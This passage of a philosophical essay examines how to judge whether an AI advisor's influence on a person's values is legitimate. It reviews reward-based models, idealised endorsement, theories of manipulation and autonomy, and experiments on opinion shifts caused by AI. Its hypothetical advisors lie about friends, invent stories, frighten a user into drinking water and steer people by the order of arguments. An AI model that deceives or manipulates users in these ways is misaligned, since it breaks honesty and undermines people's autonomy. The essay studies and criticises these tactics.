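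The preferences someone would have developed anyway are not always worth preserving either. Recall the woman whom a political movement frightened with fabricated crime reports. Suppose she would have seen the same reports on television anyway, and an honest advisor could show her they were false. Under constrained real-time reward, the advisor must not correct her if the correction would change how she comes to feel about her neighbours. Natural shifts reward evaluates the correction using the preferences she would have had after the television reports frightened her.

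### Requiring approval from every self

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow some influence without deciding in general which influence is legitimate. It first requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (UD), which means that every self expects the policy's total score to be at least as high as inaction's. Inaction always passes this test, so ParetoUD also requires Pareto efficiency, which means that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others.

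In the paper's most favourable example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook Taylor might become prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, but both of them and the current Taylor think staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD lets the system encourage either career. It also avoids the problem with real-time reward, because it compares each self's score for a policy only with that self's score for inaction and never adds scores from different selves.

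The selves usually agree less. The sceptical user would veto showing any conspiracy theories, which seems right, but in four of the five examples in the paper's main comparison, ParetoUD recommends only inaction or the system's default.

This rule is stricter than asking the person before and after a change, because it also consults selves the person never becomes. A self gets a vote if any policy open to the system has a nonzero chance of producing it. Suppose the system could teach the sceptical user how to check a source. The conspiracy theorist he could have become might hate this, and would then have a veto, even if the system was not aiming to create him. So giving an advisor new ways to manipulate people can reduce the good that the rule lets it do, since each may add a self with a veto. Excluding selves produced by manipulation would fix this, but someone would first have to decide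 which ones those are.

Unanimity doesn't guarantee decent methods either. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Under ParetoUD, the system should do this, even though the scores include a penalty for the anxiety. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. Charlie drinks as much as he wanted to, but the system gets him there by frightening him, which many people would call manipulation.

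### What the scores leave out

The paper contains a second example with the same mathematical structure as the conspiracy case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and wishes the trainer would nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave the user in the conspiracy case alone, and no rule that uses only the structure and the scores can recommend both.

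One could object that the model of Diana is incomplete, and that a fuller one would include whatever makes exercise different from conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this incompleteness, but answer that in practice it will be very hard to describe everything morally relevant, or to get people to express it as scores. Anyone who raises this objection also concedes that the difference has to come from something other than which self approves and when.

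The dynamic-reward model also doesn't explicitly include people's preferences about their own preferences. A reward function scores what the system does and what happens in the world, so it can't directly express Ana's wish to become someone who cares more about animals. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, had already argued that research on AI influence needs such preferences, and had distinguished permissible change from manipulation. The model can treat a lie and an honest argument as different actions, but the difference affects the result only if one of the selves doing the scoring minds being lied to.

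A deeper limit is that the model scores preference states only by the standards of other preference states. Ana's and Ben's changes are mirror images, so the rules that use initial, final or current preferences, or those of every self, can't tell them apart, and neither could Ana's and Ben's own approval. The baseline rules can tell them apart only if the two would have changed differently without an advisor, which has no obvious bearing on who improved. Privileged reward can do it with a reward function that favours strangers or one that favours family, but whoever picks the function has already decided who improved.

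If every self a person could become shares the same contempt for immigrants, none of those selves would challenge it. A moral realist could say that the right privileged reward function is the one that matches the moral facts, whether or not the person could ever hold it. The model allows such a function but provides no way to find it.

### Later work

Some more recent work on changing preferences leaves out the system's own influence. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that remembers a user's preferences and updates that memory when they change. *PEARL* (2026) simulates users whose preferences partly reverse on a fixed schedule, whatever the system does. Tracking such changes is useful, but an advisor designed only for that would follow Ana's new priorities equally well whether or not it had caused them.

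Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the dynamic-reward model. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. This is fair, but their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is too strong, because inaction fails the efficiency condition in cases like Taylor's. Their own sketch separates beliefs from preferences and divides preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system tries to increase the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within limits on how it may change the person.

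One limit caps how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back with their final preferences. This has the same weakness as final reward. Another caps the conflict between a person's layers of preference over time. That would help someone whose long hours at work undermine the family life he works to support. But it might also favour the wrong side. The man who looked down on immigrants sometimes felt sorry for them, and an advisor could reduce his inner conflict by ridding him of his pity. Kanwal and Tran intend these two limits to be combined with others, including safeguards against manipulation. Designers would still have to decide how much dissatisfaction and conflict to tolerate, and what counts as manipulation.

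## What the person would approve under better conditions

The woman frightened by a political movement's fabricated crime reports may be grateful for the contempt she acquired. We could ask what she would think if she knew the reports were false. If she would then drop the contempt, the change fails the test, even if she is pleased with it today. Idealised endorsement is the approval a person would give under better conditions like these.

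The usual procedure is to ask what the person would want if she had more information, made no errors of reasoning, and had time to reflect. Simple cases make this attractive. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged until learning that the man is the defence attorney. In both cases, the new information seems to have improved what the person wants.

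As with actual approval, we have to choose which Ana to ask. If we idealise Ana as she is now, she may approve of her new priorities only because she already holds them. Starting with Ana as she was a year ago favours her old priorities, but it at least tests whether she would have moved from them to the new ones if she had been better informed.

### The main versions

The philosopher Richard Brandt called his version cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes a person who draws on the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and who vividly and repeatedly calls to mind all the information that could affect a particular desire. Brandt ruled out influence from evaluative language, rewards, punishments, artificially induced feelings and anyone's prestige. On his account, any desire that survives this process is rational, whatever it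 is a desire for.

Peter Railton asks what a fully and vividly informed Ana, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual Ana to want. This can differ from what the informed Ana would want for herself, because the two need different things. An Ana who knew everything would not want to read about charities, but she would want the actual Ana to read about them.

David Lewis and Michael Smith give dispositional accounts, which define value by how people would respond in suitable conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, and something is a value if people would value it when they imagined it as fully as possible. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this requires perfect imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Smith asks what people would want if they were fully rational, which for him includes having desires that fit together. He expects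 fully rational people to end up wanting the same things, so on his account Ana and Ben could not both be right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agree.

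Brandt and Railton were mainly concerned with what is good for a person, which differs from what a person should care about. Giving to strangers may make Ana's life worse, but an informed Ana might still want her to do it. Sobel thinks his defence of idealisation applies to reasons for action in general as well as to well-being. A test of whether someone's values improved needs that broader version.

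### Comparing lives that nobody can live together

To be informed, Ana has to know what it would be like to live by each set of priorities. Velleman, Loeb, Connie Rosati and Sobel doubted that one person could know this about every life open to her. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline by the writer Gwern of Sobel's 1994 article, presents the difficulty through a series of cases.

Ana might learn about each life without living it, but living it could teach her something that no description conveys. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but the memories would change how she experienced the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can't experience another the way a person who had never kissed anyone would. If Ana instead forgot each life before starting the next, she would make each judgement knowing only one life, and the judgements might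 conflict.

The best reply is that the comparison doesn't have to be perfect. Gwern rejects the premise that the idealised judge must be infallible, because followers of any moral theory can get some cases wrong. In his thesis, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs, with a points system for ties and cycles, and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not precise. Anton Tupa argues in another thesis that a judge could assess a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it.

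These replies are enough when one option is much worse. A commenter on the outline easily prefers a day with a good book to a day of beatings by angry baboons. The replies help less with Ana's choice, because people who know both ways of life well still disagree about them, and a small error in how she imagines either could reverse the result. If Tupa is right that knowing what a life is like isn't a way of evaluating it, Ana would still have to decide how much each part should count even if she compared the two lives perfectly.

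Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices such as whether to live a religious or a secular life, where each option would make us a different person with different loves. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An Ana who had absorbed every relevant fact might care about things that the actual Ana cannot even understand, so it is unclear why the actual Ana should obey her. Rosati also objects that the full-information account identifies people with their current motivations, even though their ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations.

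Beaulieu's reply would let Ana's wish to be more generous count in the procedure. But Ana may also hold loyalty as an ideal, and the reply does not settle which ideal should take priority.

### Why these conditions and not others

David Enoch raised a different objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel summarises. Suppose Ana charges her watch's battery. She has reason to do so because there is a correct time, and a weak battery might make the watch show the wrong time. If the time were whatever her watch showed, the battery wouldn't matter. Enoch argues that the natural reason for improving a judge likewise assumes a truth that the judge is trying to find. People who hold that Ana's desires make things valuable for her therefore can't give this reason. They could rely on her actual desires instead, but those plainly go wrong at times.

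Sobel answers with the example of testing which ice cream flavour someone likes best. A careful tester would have people cleanse their palates between flavours and taste them in different orders, when equally hungry. These precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand or believe that people ought to like a particular flavour. Sobel says idealisation similarly gives people an accurate forecast of what each option would be like. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is.

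This is a good reason to add information about the options. Enoch disagreed in a reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already conceded that his objection has little force against philosophers who offer idealisation as a revision of ordinary thinking about value, and Sobel points out that many of the best-known defenders of idealisation offered it in this way.

But Sobel's answer doesn't justify every condition that people add to the procedure. Ana could forecast both options accurately without being calm, impartial or especially sympathetic. She might know how the parish hall will smell if the roof keeps leaking and what a mosquito net does for a child, but still not know which matters more. One person might advise her to think it over in a calm moment, while another might say that calm makes distant suffering too easy to ignore. An accurate forecast of the options doesn't show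 which of them is right.

A moral realist can say that the right conditions are the ones under which people most often get moral questions right. That fits Enoch's watch, but the realist then needs a way to find out which conditions those are.

### Many idealised selves

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that a person may have many idealised selves who want different things. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him its ideal world, full of intricate machines that bounce light off one another. This self says that this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the giant self has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

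A smaller example is closer to what an advisor might do. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. To be fully informed, he seems to need to read it. If he does, he will say that it opened his eyes, and if he doesn't, he may go on calling it brainwashing.

A person's present preferences may not settle which procedure to use. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on them in part when it refers to the people we wish we were, but people are often undecided about whom they wish to be. They can also choose badly, for example by preferring a procedure that locks in their beliefs before they have learned much. Asking which procedure their idealised selves would choose doesn't help, because it requires having idealised them already. It is also not enough that people would approve of a procedure after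 going through it, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could also come to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

More checking doesn't settle the matter either. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years.

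The best reply is that the differences may shrink as people learn and think more, or may not matter much. Many useful words have vague boundaries. Some people are bald, for example, even though no exact number of hairs makes someone bald. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that it would be a mistake for him. He still concludes that people have to choose which hypothetical selves to heed, and that they may reject a self even if every procedure would produce it.

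### Two orders and two endpoints

We can see how a person's idealised selves can differ by giving Ana two arguments. The first is that distance alone can't make a child's hunger matter less, so strangers should count as much as relatives. The second is that loyalty doesn't depend on who deserves it most, and that someone who weighs her own sister against a stranger has misunderstood what it is to be a sister.

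Suppose Ana's view lies on a scale from 0, where only family and parish have a claim on her, to 100, where strangers count fully. The conclusion of the argument from distance is at 100, and that of the argument from loyalty is at 0. Suppose also that Ana accepts an argument if its conclusion is within 60 points of her current view, and then moves halfway towards that conclusion. If the conclusion is further away, she decides that one of the premises must be false. Rejecting a premise because it leads to an incredible conclusion is a normal way to reason, so she needn't be making a logical mistake.

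Say Ana starts at 40 and Ben at 60. Each hears both arguments, and then hears them again as often as necessary for the result to settle:

| Person | Start | First argument | View after it | Second argument | Final view |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| Ana | 40 | Distance | 70 | Rejected | 100 |
| Ana | 40 | Loyalty | 20 | Rejected | 0 |
| Ben | 60 | Loyalty | 30 | Rejected | 0 |
| Ben | 60 | Distance | 80 | Rejected | 100 |

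If Ana hears the argument from distance first, she moves from 40 to 70. The argument from loyalty is then 70 points away, and she rejects it. Each time she hears the argument from distance again, she moves closer to 100. If she hears the argument from loyalty first, she drops to 20, rejects the argument from distance and ends near 0. Both endpoints are stable, and both pass the test, because at each one Ana has considered the same two arguments and approves of where she is.

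The order alone can also make Ana and Ben swap positions, even though both have heard the same things. Ana starts out leaning toward family and ends up siding with strangers, and Ben does the reverse.

Presenting the arguments together would give a third result. If Ana adds up the two effects, she moves up 30 points and down 20, which takes her to 50. The arguments cancel out there, so she stays, and Ben also ends at 50. This seemingly fair compromise depends on the rule for adding the effects. Hearing either argument alone just once would also move them away from 50. For example, the argument from distance would take Ana from 50 to 75, where the argument from loyalty no longer persuades her.

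The numbers in the example are invented, and real people may not reason like this. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, each participant talked with a chatbot that argued from only one moral theory, so the results don't show whether hearing both theories in different orders would lead people to different moral views. A small effect of order would be harmless if later reflection erased it. The example shows only that full information and valid reasoning don't guarantee that reflection will erase it.

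Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a related problem, in which someone would prefer to be single if she married and married if she stayed single. She would disapprove of whichever option she took, while Ana would approve of either endpoint. In both cases, the standard for judging the outcome depends on the outcome itself.

One way out is to treat Ana's two endpoints as incomparable, as a commenter on Gwern's outline suggests for cases in which equally well-informed selves recommend different lives. This is sensible, but it means we can't use the test to tell whether Ana's change was an improvement.

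### When the advisor supplies the conditions

In the philosophical versions, the better conditions are hypothetical, and no one with a stake in the result arranges them. In practice, Ana's advisor arranges many of them by choosing which facts to mention, which comparison to draw and which argument to put first. When she later says she has thought the matter through and would choose her new values again, she is judging under conditions the advisor helped create.

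In the made-up example, an advisor that presents the argument from distance first will lead Ana to 100, and one that presents the argument from loyalty first will lead her to 0. Both can state every argument fairly and tell her nothing false. In either case, Ana will have considered all the arguments and will endorse the view their order led her to. If we judge the advisor's influence by what she would want after considering all the arguments, the advisor has partly determined the standard we are using.

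If an advisor can influence how a person reflects, her approval is weaker evidence that her values improved, much as skilled manipulation makes her contentment weaker evidence. If the advisor can arrange the reflection so that people approve equally often whether or not their values improved, their approval is no evidence either way.

Brandt's restrictions would remove some of the advisor's influence. The advisor couldn't rely on its reputation for knowing everything, call one choice noble, or praise Ana each time she moved in a particular direction. But a bare list of facts still has an order, and some facts are easier to make vivid than others. An advisor could show Ana a photograph of a hungry child and give her a column of figures about the parish. Brandt would answer that Ana must represent every relevant fact vividly. But no conversation can include them all, so someone has to decide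 which to leave out.

Asking an advisor to predict what an idealised Ana would want has a similar weakness. Ana can't check the prediction the way she can check a weather forecast, because the idealised Ana will never exist to correct it.

To take the choice of order away from the advisor, researchers could give many people the same arguments in random orders and check whether the order affects the views they end up with. If it doesn't, a particular person's approval is less likely to be a product of the order, but if it does, advisors and users have reason to think approval on this question is fragile. The experiment can't show how Ana would have responded to the other order, because she can hear the arguments for the first time only once, and researchers would still be choosing which arguments to include.

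### Counting only what every idealisation favours

Under a cautious rule, a change would count as an improvement only if the person would approve of it under every reasonable idealisation. If they would disapprove under every one, the change is for the worse, and if the results are mixed, there is no verdict. An advisor couldn't pass this test by choosing a convenient order, because the other orders would count too.

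The rule works well in some cases. If the frightened woman's contempt depends entirely on the fabricated reports, she would give it up whatever order she learns the truth about them in. A change that made someone give all her money to a nonexistent charity would also fail the rule. These are the cases where idealisation was persuasive from the start, and they mostly involve false beliefs about what an action will achieve.

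The rule gives no verdict on Ana or Ben. One order takes each of them to 100 and the other takes each to 0, so no change in either direction has the support of both orders. The rule doesn't require them to go back to their old values either, because that change would fail in the same way.

If a change counts as an improvement only when every idealisation favours it, adding an idealisation can remove a verdict of improvement but never create one. If 20 idealisations each have an independent 90% chance of favouring a change, the chance that all of them favour it is only about 12%. Real idealisations would probably agree more often, because they share a starting person and many of the same facts. But varying only the order in which the person hears ten arguments produces more than 3.6 million idealisations.

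Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity would produce more verdicts, but someone would have to decide how to count the possible orders of the arguments. If we count every order equally, a view with seven slightly different arguments in its favour will come first more often than a view with three. If we group similar arguments together, the result depends on how we group them.

The word "reasonable" leaves even more undecided. Suppose the contempt that the man feels for the immigrants in his town doesn't rest on any false belief. Under some idealisations, thinking about his cousins leads him to drop it. Under another, he learns everything, reasons consistently and decides that his cousins deserve contempt as well. If that idealisation is reasonable, we can't use the rule to call losing his contempt an improvement. We could exclude it, but he is as well informed and as logical in it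 as in the others, and the most obvious reason to exclude it is that he still despises people at the end.

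## Whether the influence was legitimate

We can also judge a change by its procedural legitimacy, meaning whether it came about in an acceptable way, regardless of the values it produced. To apply this test to Ana, we need to know what the advisor told her over the year, what it kept from her, how it held her attention, and whether she could have stopped. We may find that the influence was legitimate, illegitimate, or only partly legitimate.

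Unlike approval, this test can distinguish Ana's change from Ben's opposite one, because their advisors may have used different methods. Suppose Ana's advisor answered her questions about hunger honestly, while Ben's told him, falsely, that his vegetarian friends laughed at him behind his back. Ana's change then passes the test and Ben's fails. If the advisors had swapped methods, Ben's change would pass and Ana's would fail, even though Ana would still favour strangers and Ben would still favour his family.

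Most people would say that Ben's advisor manipulated him. It is harder to say what manipulation is.

### Theories of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has failed to persuade her with reasons, and he won't use force. He could still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, play up one of her fears, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation, though they have little in common.

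On one theory, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as people imagine, because a hidden message to drink Coke would change what someone buys without any deliberation. None of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning so completely. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers some uses of framing, such as a surgeon citing a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate because patients are then more likely to agree to the operation. It doesn't cover a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because nagging isn't hidden.

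A looser version counts any influence by non-rational means. That includes nagging, but also graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine being treated as they treat others. The honest advisor did something similar by asking a man how he would judge the same conduct in his cousins.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Iago does this when he makes Othello suspect his faithful wife. But this account doesn't cover friends who pressure a boy into smoking without tricking him about anything.

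Trickery theorists also disagree about whether to judge an emotion faulty by the manipulator's own standard or by an objective one. Suppose a zealot who sincerely thinks pity is a weakness shames a woman out of feeling it. He manipulates her only if the standard is objective, and then only because her shame really is misplaced. To apply the objective standard to Ana, we would have to know how much feeling a stranger's hunger deserves, a question that a test of the process was supposed to let us avoid.

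The third candidate definition of manipulation is pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that he or she will be upset otherwise. The patient isn't convinced but could refuse, so this is neither persuasion nor coercion. Pressure doesn't explain what Iago does, though, and most philosophers who write about it claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation.

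Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence and can be open. On his view, manipulators don't care whether their method shows the target any reason to do, think or feel what they want. The nagging teenager would count as manipulative if he nags because it works and doesn't care whether it shows his parents a reason. The view also suits software because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, it defines manipulation by the function of an influence instead of anyone's intention. A website's design can therefore manipulate people even if nobody meant it to, and an advisor that flatters Ana because training rewarded flattery could manipulate her in the same way.

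This theory has trouble with manipulators who do care about reasons. The advisor that made up a story about an immigrant who drowned saving a child may have done so to show the man something true, that immigrants can be as brave as anyone. If so, it cared about his reasons and still lied to him. Klenk could answer that an event that never happened reveals no reason. But novels seem to reveal reasons, and they differ from the advisor's story in that their readers know the events are invented.

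The theories disagree about several things that Ana's advisor might do:

| What the advisor does | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a child whose life Ana's last gift saved | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear, if it chose the story to show her a real reason |
| Says openly that it is disappointed whenever she gives to the parish | No | Only if the guilt is misplaced | Yes | Yes, if it says so only because this works |
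| Often mentions distant strangers, through an accident of training | Yes, unless the theory requires intent | No | No | No, unless training kept the habit because it moved people |
| Sets out accurate arguments on both sides at her request | No | No | No | No |

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will fit every case. Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. This is sensible advice for anyone testing an advisor. "It invented a child" is a more useful finding than "it manipulated her", and people who hold different theories of manipulation can agree on it.

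Even the last row of the table has a difficulty, because an advisor has to put one argument first. In the made-up example of the arguments from distance and loyalty, the order decided where Ana ended up. Deliberate framing can be manipulative even when some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to defenders of nudges (subtle changes to how a choice is presented), who sometimes argue that it can't be. Passengers on a crowded subway can't help bumping into each other, but a man who uses the crowd to bump a rival for a job off the train has still wronged him.

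Similarly, one advisor might open with the argument from distance because it had to open with something, and another to move Ana to 100. Anyone judging the influence by the advisor's aims needs to know why it chose that order, but a transcript may not show this because Ana would hear the same words from both.

### Would the person disown the change?

Theories of manipulation mostly concern the influencer, but the philosopher John Christman's account of autonomy concerns the person influenced. In his view, even if Ana approves of a value now, it is her own only if she would not be alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Being alienated means rejecting the value, in both feeling and judgement, as something she can't accept as part of who she is, not just wishing that her year had gone differently. Christman also requires that nothing distort the reflection itself.

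This is a weaker requirement than reflective endorsement, since Ana needn't be pleased with a value as long as she doesn't disown it. It therefore allows for the many values that people absorb without choosing and never approve.

In practice, we would tell Ana everything about her year, including the advisor's slight habit of mentioning distant strangers, and see how she reacts. She might shrug and say that something had to draw her attention to them. Or she might feel that her generosity is a by-product of someone else's software and want to be rid of it. So two women with the same history and the same new values could get different verdicts. That is reasonable in a theory of what makes a value someone's own, but it would be odd for their reactions to decide whose values were better.

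The case of the woman frightened by fabricated crime reports is harder to judge if she learns the reports were false but keeps her contempt and feels no discomfort about it. Christman could say that fear still distorts her reflection, but he would need evidence of this besides the contempt itself.

### Implanted values

Philosophers of free will have challenged this kind of account with cases in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation. In a well-known example by Alfred Mele, a philosophy professor works exceptionally hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth the other professor's values. When Beth reflects on her new priorities, she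 endorses them completely.

Mele judges that the hardworking professor is autonomous and that Beth isn't, although the two now have the same values and reflect on them equally well. Only their histories differ, which supports the idea that history matters to autonomy. But if Beth learned what the dean did, she might be furious with him and still treasure her new values, because they put good philosophy above everything else. If she isn't alienated from those values, she seems to meet Christman's condition.

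Christman could reply that reflection shaped by brainwashers doesn't count. But Beth reasons as clearly as her colleague does, and the brainwashers changed the standard she reasons with. Mele's own test is whether a process bypassed the person's capacities for control over her mental life. The brainwashing bypassed Beth's, so her change fails the test however she feels about it later.

Real advisors rarely come close to this extreme. Ana used her own judgement in a year of conversations, even if the advisor also exploited it. The extreme case is easy to judge, but few philosophers have explored how such cases relate to guilt trips and flattery.

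Derk Pereboom's four cases make it harder to draw a line anywhere. In each, a man called Plum kills a woman for selfish reasons. He acts on desires he endorses, and he would have responded to some reasons not to kill her. In the first case, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his household and community trained him to reason that way before he was old enough to resist. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything.

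Pereboom argues that Plum isn't to blame in the first case and that no difference between neighbouring cases is large enough to make him blameworthy in the next. He concludes that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true. Some opponents reverse the argument by starting from the belief that people in ordinary circumstances can be to blame, and accept that a manipulated Plum could be too.

His series is about blame, but it also raises a problem for a test of legitimacy. If the test's defender rejects the neuroscientists' influence and accepts that of an ordinary childhood, they have to say where in the series the influence becomes acceptable, and why.

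### Self-determination and the power to turn back

In her work on the "value change problem", Ammann treats legitimacy as a matter of degree that depends on how far people determine the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it while it is under way.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley had no view about jazz until a recommender system showed him a stream of videos about its joys. All three end up with the same value, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how they acquired it. Ammann judges Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She finds Finley's case mixed, because he never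 went looking for jazz and the system may have weakened his ability to stop, though much less than the cult weakened Elsa's.

Finley's case is the closest of the three to Ana's. If Ana asked the advisor to help her think about distant poverty and sometimes argued back, her change resembles Daniel's. If she only asked for recipes and the advisor kept bringing up the cost of mosquito nets, it resembles Finley's.

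One commenter objected that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't turn back, comparing it to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway would be dangerous. Suppose Ana wants a change now, and a wiser, better-informed Ana would want it too, but it works only if nobody can interrupt it. Under Ammann's criterion, the fact that nobody can interrupt the change counts against it, even though everyone whose opinion seems to matter is in favour.

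Ammann found this partly persuasive, because people are sometimes better off if they can commit themselves to going on for a while. But she doubted that there is one wiser Ana to consult, and even if there were, nobody would know what that Ana would accept. She conceded that her criterion would rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone on Earth peaceful, unless people could back out. She accepted this because she thought giving up on legitimacy risked much worse outcomes.

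That is a reason for caution with buttons that affect everyone. It is less convincing for a single person's choices, because some ordinary changes are also irreversible. Parents can't undo having a child, and few people think this makes the resulting change in their values illegitimate. The change seems legitimate because they chose parenthood freely and had some idea of what it would involve. The criterion would then depend partly on consent beforehand, which can also be misleading, since Elsa may have gone to her first few meetings freely.

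The second half of Ammann's problem is that an advisor can also do wrong by preventing legitimate change. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, she argues that people who turn a value into a precise measure tend to stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Students who aim for high grades may lose sight of curiosity, which grades capture badly. An advisor that picked hobbies to suit a person's existing values could likewise make them less likely to come to love something new. So an advisor doesn't automatically pass the test by leaving people as they are.

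### Permissible preference change

Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation but never define it. They come closest in discussing preference-change preferences, a person's preferences about how their preferences form. One person may want only arguments to change her preferences, while another may be happy for songs and stories to change hers. A test based on these preferences could allow the same advisor to use a moving story with the second person but not the first, which neither Klenk's theory nor Ammann's criterion explicitly does.

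The researchers then recommend a particular set of these preferences. They argue that people have strong reason to want influence that isn't manipulative, is meant to serve their best interests and helps them towards their goals. Ammann deliberately leaves the worth of the new values out of her test, but the last two conditions bring something like it back. To judge whether the advisor helped Ana towards her goals, we have to choose between the goals she had a year ago, which included getting the parish roof repaired, and the ones she has now. Under libertarian paternalism, a body of guidance that Franklin and colleagues discuss, it is acceptable to help people pursue their own ends but not to change those ends. An advisor that set out to change Ana's values would fail that standard, however honest it was.

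The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to unconscious influence because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. His account mostly judges influence by the process by which it changes preferences. It permits learning and deliberate work on one's own character, but rules out manipulation and induced addiction.

A person's preferences about how they are influenced can change too. An advisor might spend six months persuading Ana that insisting on arguments is tiring and a little vain, then spend the next six changing her values in any direction without giving arguments, all with her approval.

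### Changes that nobody notices

If someone never notices that her values are changing, she can't slow or stop the change, or ask whether the new values suit her. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue from this in *Autonomy by Design* that for a change of values to be authentic, the person should at least be able in principle to become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity, a concept they take partly from Korsgaard.

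In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Those who had help from a writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely than the control group to argue for that side, and more likely to take it when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the assistant's bias when it matched their existing opinion, and only 30% did when it contradicted that opinion. In another experiment, people who classified medical images with help from an AI that made systematic errors kept making similar errors once the AI was gone.

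Neither result is about values in the sense of lasting standards. Misreading an image is a mistake of fact, and a view about social media measured soon after writing a post may not last. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge this gap, saying they "postulate" that repeated use causes inauthentic shifts in values. Teng and colleagues' experiment narrows the gap somewhat, because the shifts in moral ratings lasted and indirect evidence suggests that participants didn't notice the persuasion.

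"In principle" also needs a more precise meaning. Ana could have written down her priorities in January and compared them in December, so she could in principle have noticed almost any shift. If the condition requires only this, nearly every change meets it, but requiring people to actually notice as they change would rule out many harmless changes.

In a 2025 criticism, Aboodi argues that inauthentic shifts in values may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but not in themselves. Aboodi also objects that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. This second objection responds to a warning by Buijsman and colleagues that language models tend towards American values, so users from elsewhere are especially likely to absorb values that aren't their own.

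Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) reply in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* that the harm is more than manipulation. They argue that a change people don't notice can alienate them from their own identity, and that designers of AI systems have to take this into account.

Two examples help weigh the first objection. Suppose Ana moves to a new town and slowly picks up her neighbours' priorities without noticing. Another of Ammann's commenters observed that people accept such shifts whenever they join a new group. It would be strange to call this a harm. Now suppose instead that the advisor's accidental habit changed her priorities, and that she is horrified when she learns of it and no longer knows which of her commitments are hers. On theories of manipulation that require intent or carelessness, nobody manipulated her, but something has plainly gone wrong. So Aboodi seems right that going unnoticed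 doesn't make a shift harmful, and Buijsman and colleagues seem right that a shift can be harmful without a manipulator. The harm in the second example is the alienation that Christman describes, and it depends on how Ana reacts.

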